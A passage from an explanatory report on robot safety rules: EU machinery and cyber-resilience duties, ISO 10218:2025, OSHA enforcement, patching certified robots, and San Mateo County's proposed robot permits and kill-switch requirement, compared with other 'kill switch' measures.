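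The main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to deliver products with secure default settings, fix vulnerabilities and provide security updates for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Where technically feasible, they must provide security updates separately from new features, so a factory can fix a flaw without changing how its robots work. The requirement for secure defaults would have been particularly useful for the MiR100.

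Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Mercer (2026) explains in *EU cyber-reporting rules start September 11* that manufacturers must report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The first warning can be due within 24 hours of the manufacturer learning of the event. The duty also covers products sold before the law took effect.

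Few of the known robot flaws would have triggered such a report. There was no sign of attacks using CVE-2026-8153 when Universal Robots disclosed it, and the published attacks on MiR and Unitree robots were demonstrations. Flaws that have only been demonstrated fall under the duty to fix vulnerabilities, which doesn't start until December 2027. Reporting will become more valuable if real attacks begin, because manufacturers must also inform affected users. If an attacker halted the cobots in one factory, a warning could let other owners disconnect theirs before they were attacked too.

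### ISO 10218:2025 and its American version

Laws set general goals, and standards describe how to reach them. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, published in February 2025, covers the robot itself, which ISO treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2, also published in 2025, covers the finished installation, from design and commissioning to maintenance and disposal. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" in Part 1 because it holds that only an application can be collaborative.

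The previous edition of the standard, from 2011, required a manually operated emergency stop at every control station that could start the robot moving, including the teach pendant. ISO's list of the main changes in the 2025 edition doesn't mention any relaxation of this rule. Part 1 now has separate clauses on emergency, protective and normal stops. IBF Solutions explains that the normal stop is partly meant to discourage people from misusing the emergency stop. Workers with a convenient way to pause the robot have less reason to use the emergency stop for routine pauses.

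The standard's minimum reliability for safety functions is still performance level d with two channels that monitor each other. According to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the automation company KEBA, designers can now also use the grading system of another standard, IEC 62061. Under that system, the design must either tolerate one hardware fault or have a dangerous failure rate below 4.43 in 10 million per hour. At that rate, 10,000 robots that each run 2,000 hours a year would have just under 9 dangerous failures of a safety function a year in total. Universal Robots' published rate is well within this limit. A new annex lists the mandatory and optional safety functions. The standard also divides robots into two classes, which affect how reliable their safety functions must be.

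None of these figures covers attacks, which the standard handles separately. ISO says the new requirements cover cybersecurity "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety", so they exclude theft of production data, for example. Part 1 has one clause on cybersecurity in the robot's design and another on what the instruction handbook must include about it. Other clauses cover how safety settings are entered and how safety signals are communicated. IDEC, which makes safety switches, lists new sections on cybersecurity and remote control for robot applications.

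The standard covers security in less detail than stopping. The design clause on cybersecurity takes up less than one of its 95 pages, and none of the other standards that Part 1 makes binding is about cybersecurity. A short clause can still impose a strict duty, but engineers will need more detailed guidance, such as the IEC 62443 family of standards, on how to protect a safety controller.

If the EU officially lists a harmonised standard, a manufacturer who follows it can presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European edition of the robot standard, ISO (2025), includes a table that matches its clauses to EU requirements. The table lists three clauses for the emergency stop but has no row for protection against corruption, and its headings are those of the old directive. Following the standard is therefore good evidence that a robot has a proper emergency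 stop, but it does not establish that the robot meets the new duties against tampering.

The standard also covers fewer places than the law. ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out consumer products, medical robots and service robots in public places. The Machinery Regulation protects consumers as well as workers, so it generally covers a robot that serves or dances in a European restaurant. It exempts some machines, including those built for research and temporary use in laboratories. Exhibitors may also show a non-compliant robot at a trade fair if a sign makes its status clear, but they must take adequate measures to protect people during demonstrations.

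In the United States, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an industry group, publishes the national version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* notes that the earlier ISO edition had also become an American standard under the R15.06 name. Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* reports that A3 counts cybersecurity among the important changes. It also quotes Roberta Nelson Shea, who leads the responsible ISO working group and works for Universal Robots. People in her position know the machines well, but their employers have to pay for whatever the standard requires, which is one reason to let lawmakers decide how much protection is enough.

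### What the standard means in an American workplace

R15.06 is a voluntary standard, so ignoring it does not in itself break federal law. OSHA can still act under the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of serious recognised hazards. OSHA has to show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and that a feasible remedy was available. A published standard can help OSHA by documenting that the industry knows about the hazard and has a remedy.

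That makes a missing emergency stop a fairly easy case. Robot standards have required one for many years, and a button is cheap. A safety controller open to the whole network would be a harder case. The new cybersecurity clauses help to show that the industry recognises the danger, but OSHA would also have to argue that serious injury was likely. An employer could answer that no published accident involves a hacked cobot, and OSHA has much less evidence of likely injury here than it has for an unguarded press.

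Some of OSHA's binding rules for machines in general also apply to robots. Employers must guard dangerous moving parts and must follow the lockout rule when people service equipment. That rule expressly excludes push buttons as devices for isolating energy, so an employer cannot replace the padlock on the main switch with an emergency stop, however reliable.

OSHA regulates employers, so it cannot order a manufacturer to redesign a controller. Customers can fill some of this gap by requiring compliance with R15.06, a voluntary standard, in their purchase contracts. Injured people can also sue the manufacturer, and a court may consider whether the robot met the standard. Restaurant guests and other visitors are not employees, so the general duty clause does not protect them. States such as California run their own workplace safety programmes, which must be at least as effective as the federal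 one.

### The cost of two laws in one year

In January 2026, five European industry associations asked the Commission to postpone the anti-tampering duties and the five-year log requirement until 11 December 2027, when most of the Cyber Resilience Act takes effect. CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) argues that manufacturers would otherwise go through two rounds of compliance within 11 months. The associations represent makers of machine tools and of farm, construction, garden and materials-handling machinery, but none specifically represents robot manufacturers.

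They estimate the cost at more than €1 million per platform architecture (a shared technical basis for several products). The items they list total €1.33 million, including €1.2 million for six full-time employees over two years. A manufacturer that sells 10,000 cobots on one platform would spend €133 per robot, a small part of the price. One that builds 50 special machines would spend €26,600 on each. The cost objection is therefore serious for small makers of specialised machines but weak for makers of popular cobots.

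The associations put the additional cost of duplicated work for certain manufacturers at €5 million, but they give too little detail to check that figure. They call 70 percent of these costs "generic and unavoidable", which suggests that a delay would save only part of the money. Their complaint about guidance is stronger, because they did not expect the harmonised standards on tampering before late 2026, which would leave manufacturers only weeks to apply them.

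The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) had already opposed an earlier version of the request. It said that manufacturers had known about the requirements for years, and that those who had not prepared would probably not use extra time well. It also warned that buyers would hardly be able to tell protected machines from unprotected ones for years afterwards. *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’*, published on the website of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, repeats the union's position that extra time must not make workers less safe.

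ETUC is right that both machines would carry the same CE mark, and that the Cyber Resilience Act does not fully cover the Machinery Regulation's requirements. A manufacturer could issue security updates promptly and still leave the safety settings easy to change. The associations have a fair point about late standards, but authorities could respond by publishing practical guidance and taking a manufacturer's honest efforts into account. The July amendment did not include the delay.

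### Robots already in service

The new rules do little for the robots that factories already own. Member states must continue to allow the sale of machines that manufacturers put on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027, and ISO 10218-1:2025 excludes robots built before its publication. Critics can fairly object that the rules focus on new robots when most of those in use are older.

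Lawmakers have practical reasons not to apply these requirements to existing robots. Many older safety controllers cannot check a digital signature or keep a protected log, and replacing them could cost almost as much as a new robot. Owners required to upgrade might also improvise changes to a safety system that worked.

An old robot can come under the new law if someone changes it substantially, but not merely through continued use. A substantial change is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. For example, an owner might fit a saw to an arm designed for packing boxes and then need a new light barrier whose signal the safety controller has to process. The owner would then take on a manufacturer's duties.

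Employers have to protect all other old robots. A separate EU directive on work equipment requires them to keep machines safe throughout their use and to make sure they have an emergency stop where appropriate. The directive contains no detailed rules on tampering, but employers must still assess the risks of the equipment they provide. Separating older robots from other networks and changing default passwords would reduce those risks at little cost. Medium-sized and large companies in several manufacturing industries also have general cybersecurity duties under the EU's NIS2 directive. A workshop with ten employees usually has no such duties, even if it uses the same cobot.

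### Patching a certified machine

Safety engineers prefer to leave a working system alone because an assessor examines a particular version of the safety software, and any later change could introduce a fault or require new tests. Security engineers want to install a fix as soon as a flaw becomes public. If a factory always waits for new safety tests, a known flaw may stay open for months, but an update installed before those tests may make a robot arm take longer to stop.

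Manufacturers can avoid much of this conflict by keeping the safety controller's software separate from the rest. Most fixes would then change only the main computer's software, and the assessor's conclusions about the safety software would still hold. After an update, a technician would check that the safety configuration's checksum had not changed, test the emergency stop and, if the update affects movement, measure the stopping distance. The Machinery Regulation requires a log of safety software versions, which would show whether the update had changed any safety software it should not have.

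Some owners worry that installing a patch makes them legally responsible for a modified machine. The regulation does not count changes the manufacturer planned as substantial modifications, so installing an official security update as instructed would not normally make the owner responsible, though installing an unofficial fix might.

If an update affects the safety controller, the owner may have to wait for test results. In the meantime, the owner can protect the robot by isolating it from the network if the arm can work without the connection. If it can't, a firewall can limit the traffic that reaches the robot.

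### One assessment for safety and security

The Machinery Regulation makes foreseeable attacks part of the manufacturer's safety duties, so safety and security engineers now have to work together. If a robot arm could hit a worker's head, the safety engineer lists what protects the worker, such as a speed limit, a scanner and a padded gripper. The security engineer then works out who could change each of these and from where. An attacker on the network might be able to change the speed limit and the scanner's zone, but not the padding. The engineers can then see which settings most need protection from tampering, and they may find that a softer gripper would protect the worker better than another password.

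They then have to check together that each security measure is safe. A pendant that locks after three wrong passwords must still allow an emergency stop. A firewall must not delay safety messages so much that it causes false stops. An automatic update must never restart a robot while someone is reaching into it.

A safety assessment can remain valid for years if the installation does not change, but a security assessment can become outdated as soon as someone publishes a new attack. The engineers should therefore agree in advance which events will require a new security assessment, such as the discovery of a vulnerability in the robot's software or a new connection to the office network.

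### Manufacturer, integrator and employer

Dividing responsibility among three parties creates a risk that each will rely on the others. The MiR100 is a good example, because nobody had changed the default password of the safety PLC when it became part of the robot. The laws and standards do not allocate every task, but a workable division would look like this:

| Task | Robot manufacturer | Integrator | Employer |
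|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Builds it into the arm and pendant | Connects it to the rest of the cell | Keeps it within reach and tests it |
| Safety settings | Makes unauthorised changes difficult | Chooses limits and replaces default passwords | Controls access and compares checksums |
| Security updates | Supplies them | Explains how to retest the cell | Installs them |
| Network | Closes services that most customers do not need | Connects only what the job requires | Keeps robots apart from office computers |

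EU law reduces the gap by making one party responsible for the complete machine. An integrator who sells a finished robot cell is legally its manufacturer, even if another company made the arm, and so is a factory that builds a cell for its own use. Neither can excuse an unprotected safety controller on the grounds that it came from a supplier. The arm's maker also has duties, because the safety requirements apply to incomplete machines where relevant. These duties matter because an integrator can choose a good password but cannot add a signature check to a controller that lacks one.

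Responsibility is least clear a few years after installation. The arm's maker may publish an update for a robot cell it has never seen, the integrator's contract may have ended, and the employer may have nobody who can judge whether the update affects the emergency stop. American employers get even less help from the law, since no general federal rule requires the maker of an industrial robot to supply updates. A purchase contract can settle this by stating who will install security updates, who will test the stop afterwards, and for how many years.

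## San Mateo County's robot permits and other demands for a kill switch

Federal workplace law does not protect restaurant guests from robots, and California has no general rules for commercial humanoids. In 2026, San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, began to address part of this with a permit for businesses that use robots. The first version of the plan included a kill switch. Press accounts of the later version don't mention one, and no account of either version mentions protection against tampering.

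### From a resolution to an ordinance

On 11 August 2026, the county's Board of Supervisors unanimously adopted a resolution written by Supervisor Ray Mueller. KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots* reports that it directed county staff to draft an ordinance, a local law. The resolution itself required nothing of a restaurant with a robot. But ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) listed permits and emergency kill switches among "the new requirements", so viewers could easily have thought the switch was already compulsory.

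Mueller had set out his conditions for a permit before the vote, as Cartwright reported in *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots*. A business would have to show that its robots had emergency kill switches, met sanitation standards and complied with the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). The robots could have no active recalls and no pattern of catastrophic failure. A trained person on site should supervise them at all times.

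Five weeks later, on 15 September, the supervisors voted 4–0 to advance an ordinance. It would apply only in unincorporated areas, the parts of the county outside any city, according to The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026). Businesses would have to disclose information about their robots' safety and manufacturer, and assess the economic impact of using them. For each worker a robot displaces, the business would have to offer another job with at least equal pay, give 60 days' notice plus severance, or pay a fee towards retraining. TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026) reported on 18 September that the ordinance was still awaiting final adoption and would take effect 30 days after it. It is unclear whether the supervisors have since adopted it.

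It is also unclear whether the drafted ordinance still includes the kill switch. Neither The Almanac nor TechSpot mentions it, but both accounts are short and focus on jobs, so they may have left it out. The ordinance may instead only ask, on the disclosure form, whether a robot has a stop button. That would be a weaker measure, because a business could truthfully answer no and might still get its permit.

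### Robots inside and outside the permit system

The September ordinance covers more kinds of machine than the August resolution, which was about humanoids. According to TechSpot, a business needs a permit for a robot that has a rechargeable lithium-ion battery, uses cameras or sensors, and works with some autonomy in a space open to workers or the public. Under that description, a humanoid waiter would need a permit, and so would a wheeled transport robot like the MiR100 if it runs on such a battery.

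Most cobot arms would not need a permit. An arm bolted to a bench usually runs on wall power, so it has no battery that would bring it under the ordinance. KQED's examples of robots already working in the region include arms that make coffee at San Francisco's airport, and such arms could presumably keep operating without a permit. The battery test makes sense for a law about fires, but it is a poor way to decide which robots need a stop button, because an arm without a battery can still hit someone or spill boiling water.

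The geographical limit excludes many more robots, because most of the county's residents live in cities, which make their own rules. The Haidilao restaurant where staff wrestled with a dancing humanoid is in Cupertino, a city in the neighbouring county, so the ordinance would not have applied there. A city council that wanted similar rules could still copy the ordinance's text, including whatever definition of a kill switch it contains.

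### What a permit applicant could call a kill switch

Mueller's August proposal called for emergency kill switches, but the published accounts do not define the term. The owner of a Unitree G1 might therefore present the key combination on its handheld controller as a kill switch, and the owner of another robot might present a stop symbol in a phone app. A county official could watch both robots stop on command and approve them, but neither demonstration would show whether a guest could stop the robot while its operator was in another room.

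The ADA condition could help settle where the button goes. The federal design standards under that law put most fixed controls in buildings between 38 and 122 centimetres above the floor, so that someone in a wheelchair can reach them. These heights are a sensible starting point, though the standards were not written for walking machines. On a humanoid 1.7 metres tall, a button between the shoulder blades would be out of reach for many wheelchair users and most small children. A button on each hip would be easier to reach, but closer to the robot's swinging hands.

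The word "kill" is also a problem because it suggests that the robot should lose all power at once, which would make a two-legged robot collapse. If the county used the word without defining it, an applicant with a safer robot that sat down before cutting its power might have to explain to an official why the power did not cut immediately. The local coverage includes no comments on the switch from robot makers or safety engineers.

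The August conditions would have done very little to keep out robots vulnerable to tampering. One condition bars robots with active recalls, but manufacturers normally answer security flaws with a software update or a warning, not a recall. When Olivier Laflamme published his two ways of taking over a G1 in August 2026, an owner could have truthfully told the county that the robot was under no recall, and could also have said that it had no pattern of catastrophic failure, since the attacks were demonstrations. The robot would have met both conditions despite a flaw that let someone nearby take control of the computer that makes it walk.

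The disclosure rule in the September ordinance is more promising, because the county could use it to ask which software version each robot runs, whether the stop works without the main computer, and who can change the safety settings. Most restaurant owners would have to get the answers from the manufacturer. That would be useful too, because a manufacturer that receives the same question from every customer has a reason to publish the answer.

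### A person on site at all times

Constant supervision would probably have protected people more than the switch alone, because it puts someone in the room who knows where the switch is. How much more depends on whether the supervisor carries a stop button. Suppose a humanoid starts knocking over tables 6 metres from its supervisor, who takes 1 second to notice. A supervisor holding a stop button can then press it almost immediately. If the only button is on the robot, the supervisor must first cover the 6 metres, which takes another 3 seconds at a brisk 2 metres per second, and then reach past the robot's arms.

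Requiring a supervisor on site is also by far the more expensive condition. In San Francisco, outside the county, Tau Robotics hires out humanoids to clean homes and offices for $30 an hour. KQED, citing the company's website, reports that human operators supervise them remotely. Remote supervision would not have met Mueller's August conditions. A supervisor on site earning California's minimum wage of $16.90 an hour would cost more than half of what the customer pays, before the company had paid for the robot. At that price, many businesses would employ a human cleaner instead, and a labour council might not object to that.

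A remote operator watches through the robot's cameras and stops it over a network connection. If an intruder takes over the robot's computer, the operator could lose both the picture and the ability to stop the robot, a risk that a price comparison leaves out. A person in the room would still see the robot and could stop it with a button on its body, if that button did not depend on the same computer.

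### Fires, jobs and the sponsor's reasons

Mueller's main argument was about batteries. He knew from his work on the county's Emergency Services Council about fires caused by "thermal runaway", in which a damaged lithium-ion cell heats itself and then nearby cells. He wanted permit fees, instead of local taxes, to pay for the special equipment such fires require. Richard Seguine, a spokesman for the firefighters' union, told the supervisors that more humanoids in homes and workplaces could mean more of these fires, which burn hotter and release more toxins than ordinary ones.

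A kill switch does almost nothing against this danger because the heat comes from chemical reactions inside the cells, which continue when the motors are off. Firefighters might want a way to disconnect the battery before handling the robot, but that is a different control from an emergency stop, and even a disconnected battery can burn.

Mueller also warned that humanoids could interfere with an evacuation. A stop button could make this worse, because a robot that halts in a doorway is an obstacle, and a limp humanoid weighing 35 kilograms or more is heavy to move. An evacuation requirement would therefore have to ensure that staff can stop the robot and then push, drag or drive it out of the way.

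His other aim was to collect permit data, which he told KQED would help the county track job losses, fires and other safety problems, and which he called "like gold to public agencies". He also said that the legislation was not meant to prohibit the technology "or even put guardrails on it". That is hard to reconcile with his own list, because a compulsory stop and a compulsory supervisor are guardrails in the ordinary sense. The statement does suggest that the switch was never central to the plan, which may explain why it is absent from the September coverage.

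The register could improve security more than Mueller suggested. Nobody seems to know, for example, how many owners of older MiR robots have changed the password on the safety controller. A county with a list of local robots, their models and their software versions could write to every affected business the week a flaw became public and ask it to confirm that someone had fixed the flaw. This would cost little and require no new hardware. The county would have to guard the list, because a thief or an attacker could use it to find vulnerable robots.

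### Whether a county should act, and whether it is too early

Julie Lind, who represents the county's labour council, supported the resolution. She told KQED that robots in restaurants, factories and shops raise questions about emergency response and about "who is accountable when something goes wrong". A permit partly settles who is accountable by naming a business that must answer to the county, but it does not enable that business to fix a controller it did not build.

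In KQED's paraphrase, Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thought it was "not a bad idea" to start considering legislation. But he expects engineers to need at least ten more years to build humanoids that can do practical tasks. He said humanoids walk and do backflips well but have very poor motor skills, which he attributes partly to a lack of training data. He has written that large language models learned from the equivalent of 100,000 years of data, while the largest dataset for humanoids holds about one year.

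Goldberg's forecast looks too slow for simple, repetitive work. Agility's Digit already moves containers in warehouses, and TechSpot reports that Japan Airlines is testing humanoids as baggage handlers at Tokyo's Haneda airport. Lind says she is seeing pilot projects in home cleaning, manufacturing and warehouses. Even if Goldberg is right about usefulness, that wouldn't mean a stop button can wait, because a robot needs very little skill to hurt someone. The humanoid in Cupertino was there to dance, and a machine that can do a backflip but can't judge where a plate is may be dangerous years before it is much help.

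In *Instead of regulating robots, county should try to attract the robot-making industry*, Dave Price, editor of the local Daily Post, opposed any regulation. He argued that high minimum wages had already pushed businesses towards automation, so the county should profit from the demand by recruiting robot makers, who would bring well-paid jobs and tax revenue. He said the area had lost Oracle and Tesla partly because of high taxes and "oppressive regulations". If rules were necessary, he wanted the county to write them with the industry.

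Price's argument is weaker against this permit than against regulation in general. The ordinance applies to businesses that use robots in the county's unincorporated areas, so a company that designed robots there and sold them elsewhere would need permits only for those it ran around its own staff or visitors. A small restaurant would be affected more, since it would have to pay a fee and write two plans before trying out one machine. Price does not discuss emergency stops, though according to a sidebar to his column, home robots must "move safely around children". His proposal to work with industry is a good idea for the switch in particular, because engineers know how each robot can stop safely. But companies should not make the final decision about it, since they would pay for whatever the rule required.

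A reader who replied to the column raised the better objection, that such subjects belong to state or federal lawmakers. A manufacturer can't reasonably build one stop for San Mateo County and another for the county next door, and a county is unlikely to employ anyone who can examine a safety controller. Mueller expects the state or federal government to regulate humanoids eventually, as California already does with autonomous vehicles, but he wants the county to lead in the meantime. That seems reasonable for fees, fire equipment and a register, which a county can handle well. For the technical design of a stop, the county would do better to refer to an existing standard such as ISO 13850 than to invent a definition.

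Holly Elmore of Pause AI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, welcomed the resolution but told ABC7 that it is hard to anticipate what could go wrong. That difficulty is one of the best reasons for a stop button, which works even if nobody predicted or understood the fault. But somebody still has to notice the danger in time, which is a reason not to rely on the button alone. Elmore concluded that frontier AI development should pause, which would do little about robots already on sale.

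### Other switches under the same name

Elsewhere, lawmakers and officials have made similar-sounding demands that address different dangers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an AI model. China's planned ethics standard for humanoids would require a one-press switch for the robot's "emotional mode". The American Security Robotics Act, by contrast, would restrict purchases of robots out of concern that somebody could control them remotely.

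| Measure | Who holds the switch | What it stops | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency-stop button on a robot | Anyone within reach | That robot's motors | A prankster or saboteur on site |
| San Mateo's August proposal | Not defined in published accounts | A commercial humanoid | Depends on the design |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | An AI model | An official, or someone who forges an order |
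| China's planned ethics standard | The robot's user | Emotional behaviour | Few people, with little physical harm |
| American Security Robotics Act | Nobody; it restricts purchases | Sales of some robots | A government favouring certain suppliers |

An order from Homeland Security would come too late to help a person whom a robot was pressing against a wall, because officials would first have to learn of the danger, decide that it justified an order and reach the company that runs the model. A worker beside the robot could press a button in a second, but the button is useless against a model that is causing harm from a data centre. The two measures address different dangers, so passing one would not provide the protection of the other.

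A government order to shut down an AI model could affect robots that depend on it remotely. A humanoid in a warehouse, for example, might get instructions such as "take this box to the third shelf" from a large model in a data centre, while a computer in its body keeps it balanced. If the model were shut down, a well-designed robot would detect that instructions had stopped arriving, put down the box and wait. A badly designed one might keep walking on its last instruction. If the order also shut down the software that keeps the robot upright, the robot would fall. A robot that ran its own copy of the model without a network connection would carry on as before. For such an order to make robots safe, the rules would also have to require robots to respond safely to losing the model, and this would have to be tested by cutting the connection while they were working.

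The Chinese switch is the most likely to confuse somebody in an emergency. A parent whose child has a hand caught in a robot's elbow will press whatever looks like an off switch. If that turns off only the friendly voice, the elbow keeps closing and the parent loses a second or two. ISO 13850 reserves a red button on a yellow background for the emergency stop, and manufacturers could avoid most of the danger by giving the emotional switch a different colour and putting it somewhere else. The switch may be sensible for its own purpose, which is to protect people who could become attached to a machine that imitates feelings, and the user is the right person to control it.

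The purchase restrictions address a real danger, because whoever can send software to a robot can usually stop it and may be able to steer it. But the flaws in the arms from Universal Robots and the vehicles from MiR, both Danish companies, were unintentional and let outsiders in. A government office that bought only from trusted suppliers would still need to know whether an outsider could rewrite the safety settings.

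The American demands are also in tension with each other. A remote kill switch on every robot would give another way in to the outsiders whom the purchase restrictions are meant to keep out. Engineers can reduce the conflict by using a small receiver wired only to trigger the stop, so that it cannot start a motor or load a program. Someone who stole its key could halt the robot, which is dangerous if it is a humanoid on a staircase, but could not use the receiver to walk it into a crowd. Sending the shutdown command through the robot's ordinary remote-access software does not guarantee this limit.

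### Who should be able to press it

When a stop button controls a single robot, everyone nearby should be able to press it, including a guest who has never seen a robot before, because an unnecessary stop usually wastes a few minutes, while a missing one can kill someone. Employers should make clear that nobody needs permission to press it. The person who loses money from a stop, typically the manager, is badly placed to judge whether a frightened worker was right to press the button.

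Giving many people access to a stop is riskier when one command can stop many machines. Suppose a manufacturer gave a remote stop for all its robots to 500 people, such as police officers and fire crews across a region, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the key stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. With five holders it would be about 0.5 percent. These numbers are invented, and real thefts would not be independent, but they illustrate why a fleet-wide stop should not be as widely available as a red button. Giving each fire crew a key that works only on robots in the building it has been called to would limit the damage from a theft, but the system would have to track where every robot is.

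Each possible holder of a fleet-wide stop also has a different reason to misuse it or hesitate to use it. A manufacturer knows the machines best and can act fastest when a flaw becomes public, but it could also switch off a customer's robot over a late payment, or delay a stop that would embarrass the company. An employer knows what the robots are doing at that moment but loses production while they are stopped. A government has no sales to protect, but it knows less about the robots and could use the power against a business it disliked.

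Splitting the power to stop robots would help. The employer could stop its own fleet without asking anyone. The manufacturer could stop robots across many customers only if two people approved it, and only for a documented danger. A government could order such a stop, subject to later court review, but could not trigger it directly. Every use would go into a record that the affected owners can read. Getting two approvals would take some minutes, which is acceptable for a flaw that threatens thousands of robots over days, but not for an arm that is crushing someone now.

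San Mateo's supervisors do not seem to have proposed any remote power of this kind. Mueller also wanted a trained person on site, so the switch is most naturally read as a control for people in the room, which is also the version hardest to abuse remotely. To get that version, the county would have to specify that the control must be on the robot and work even when the main computer does not, and that the robot must come to rest without falling on anyone.
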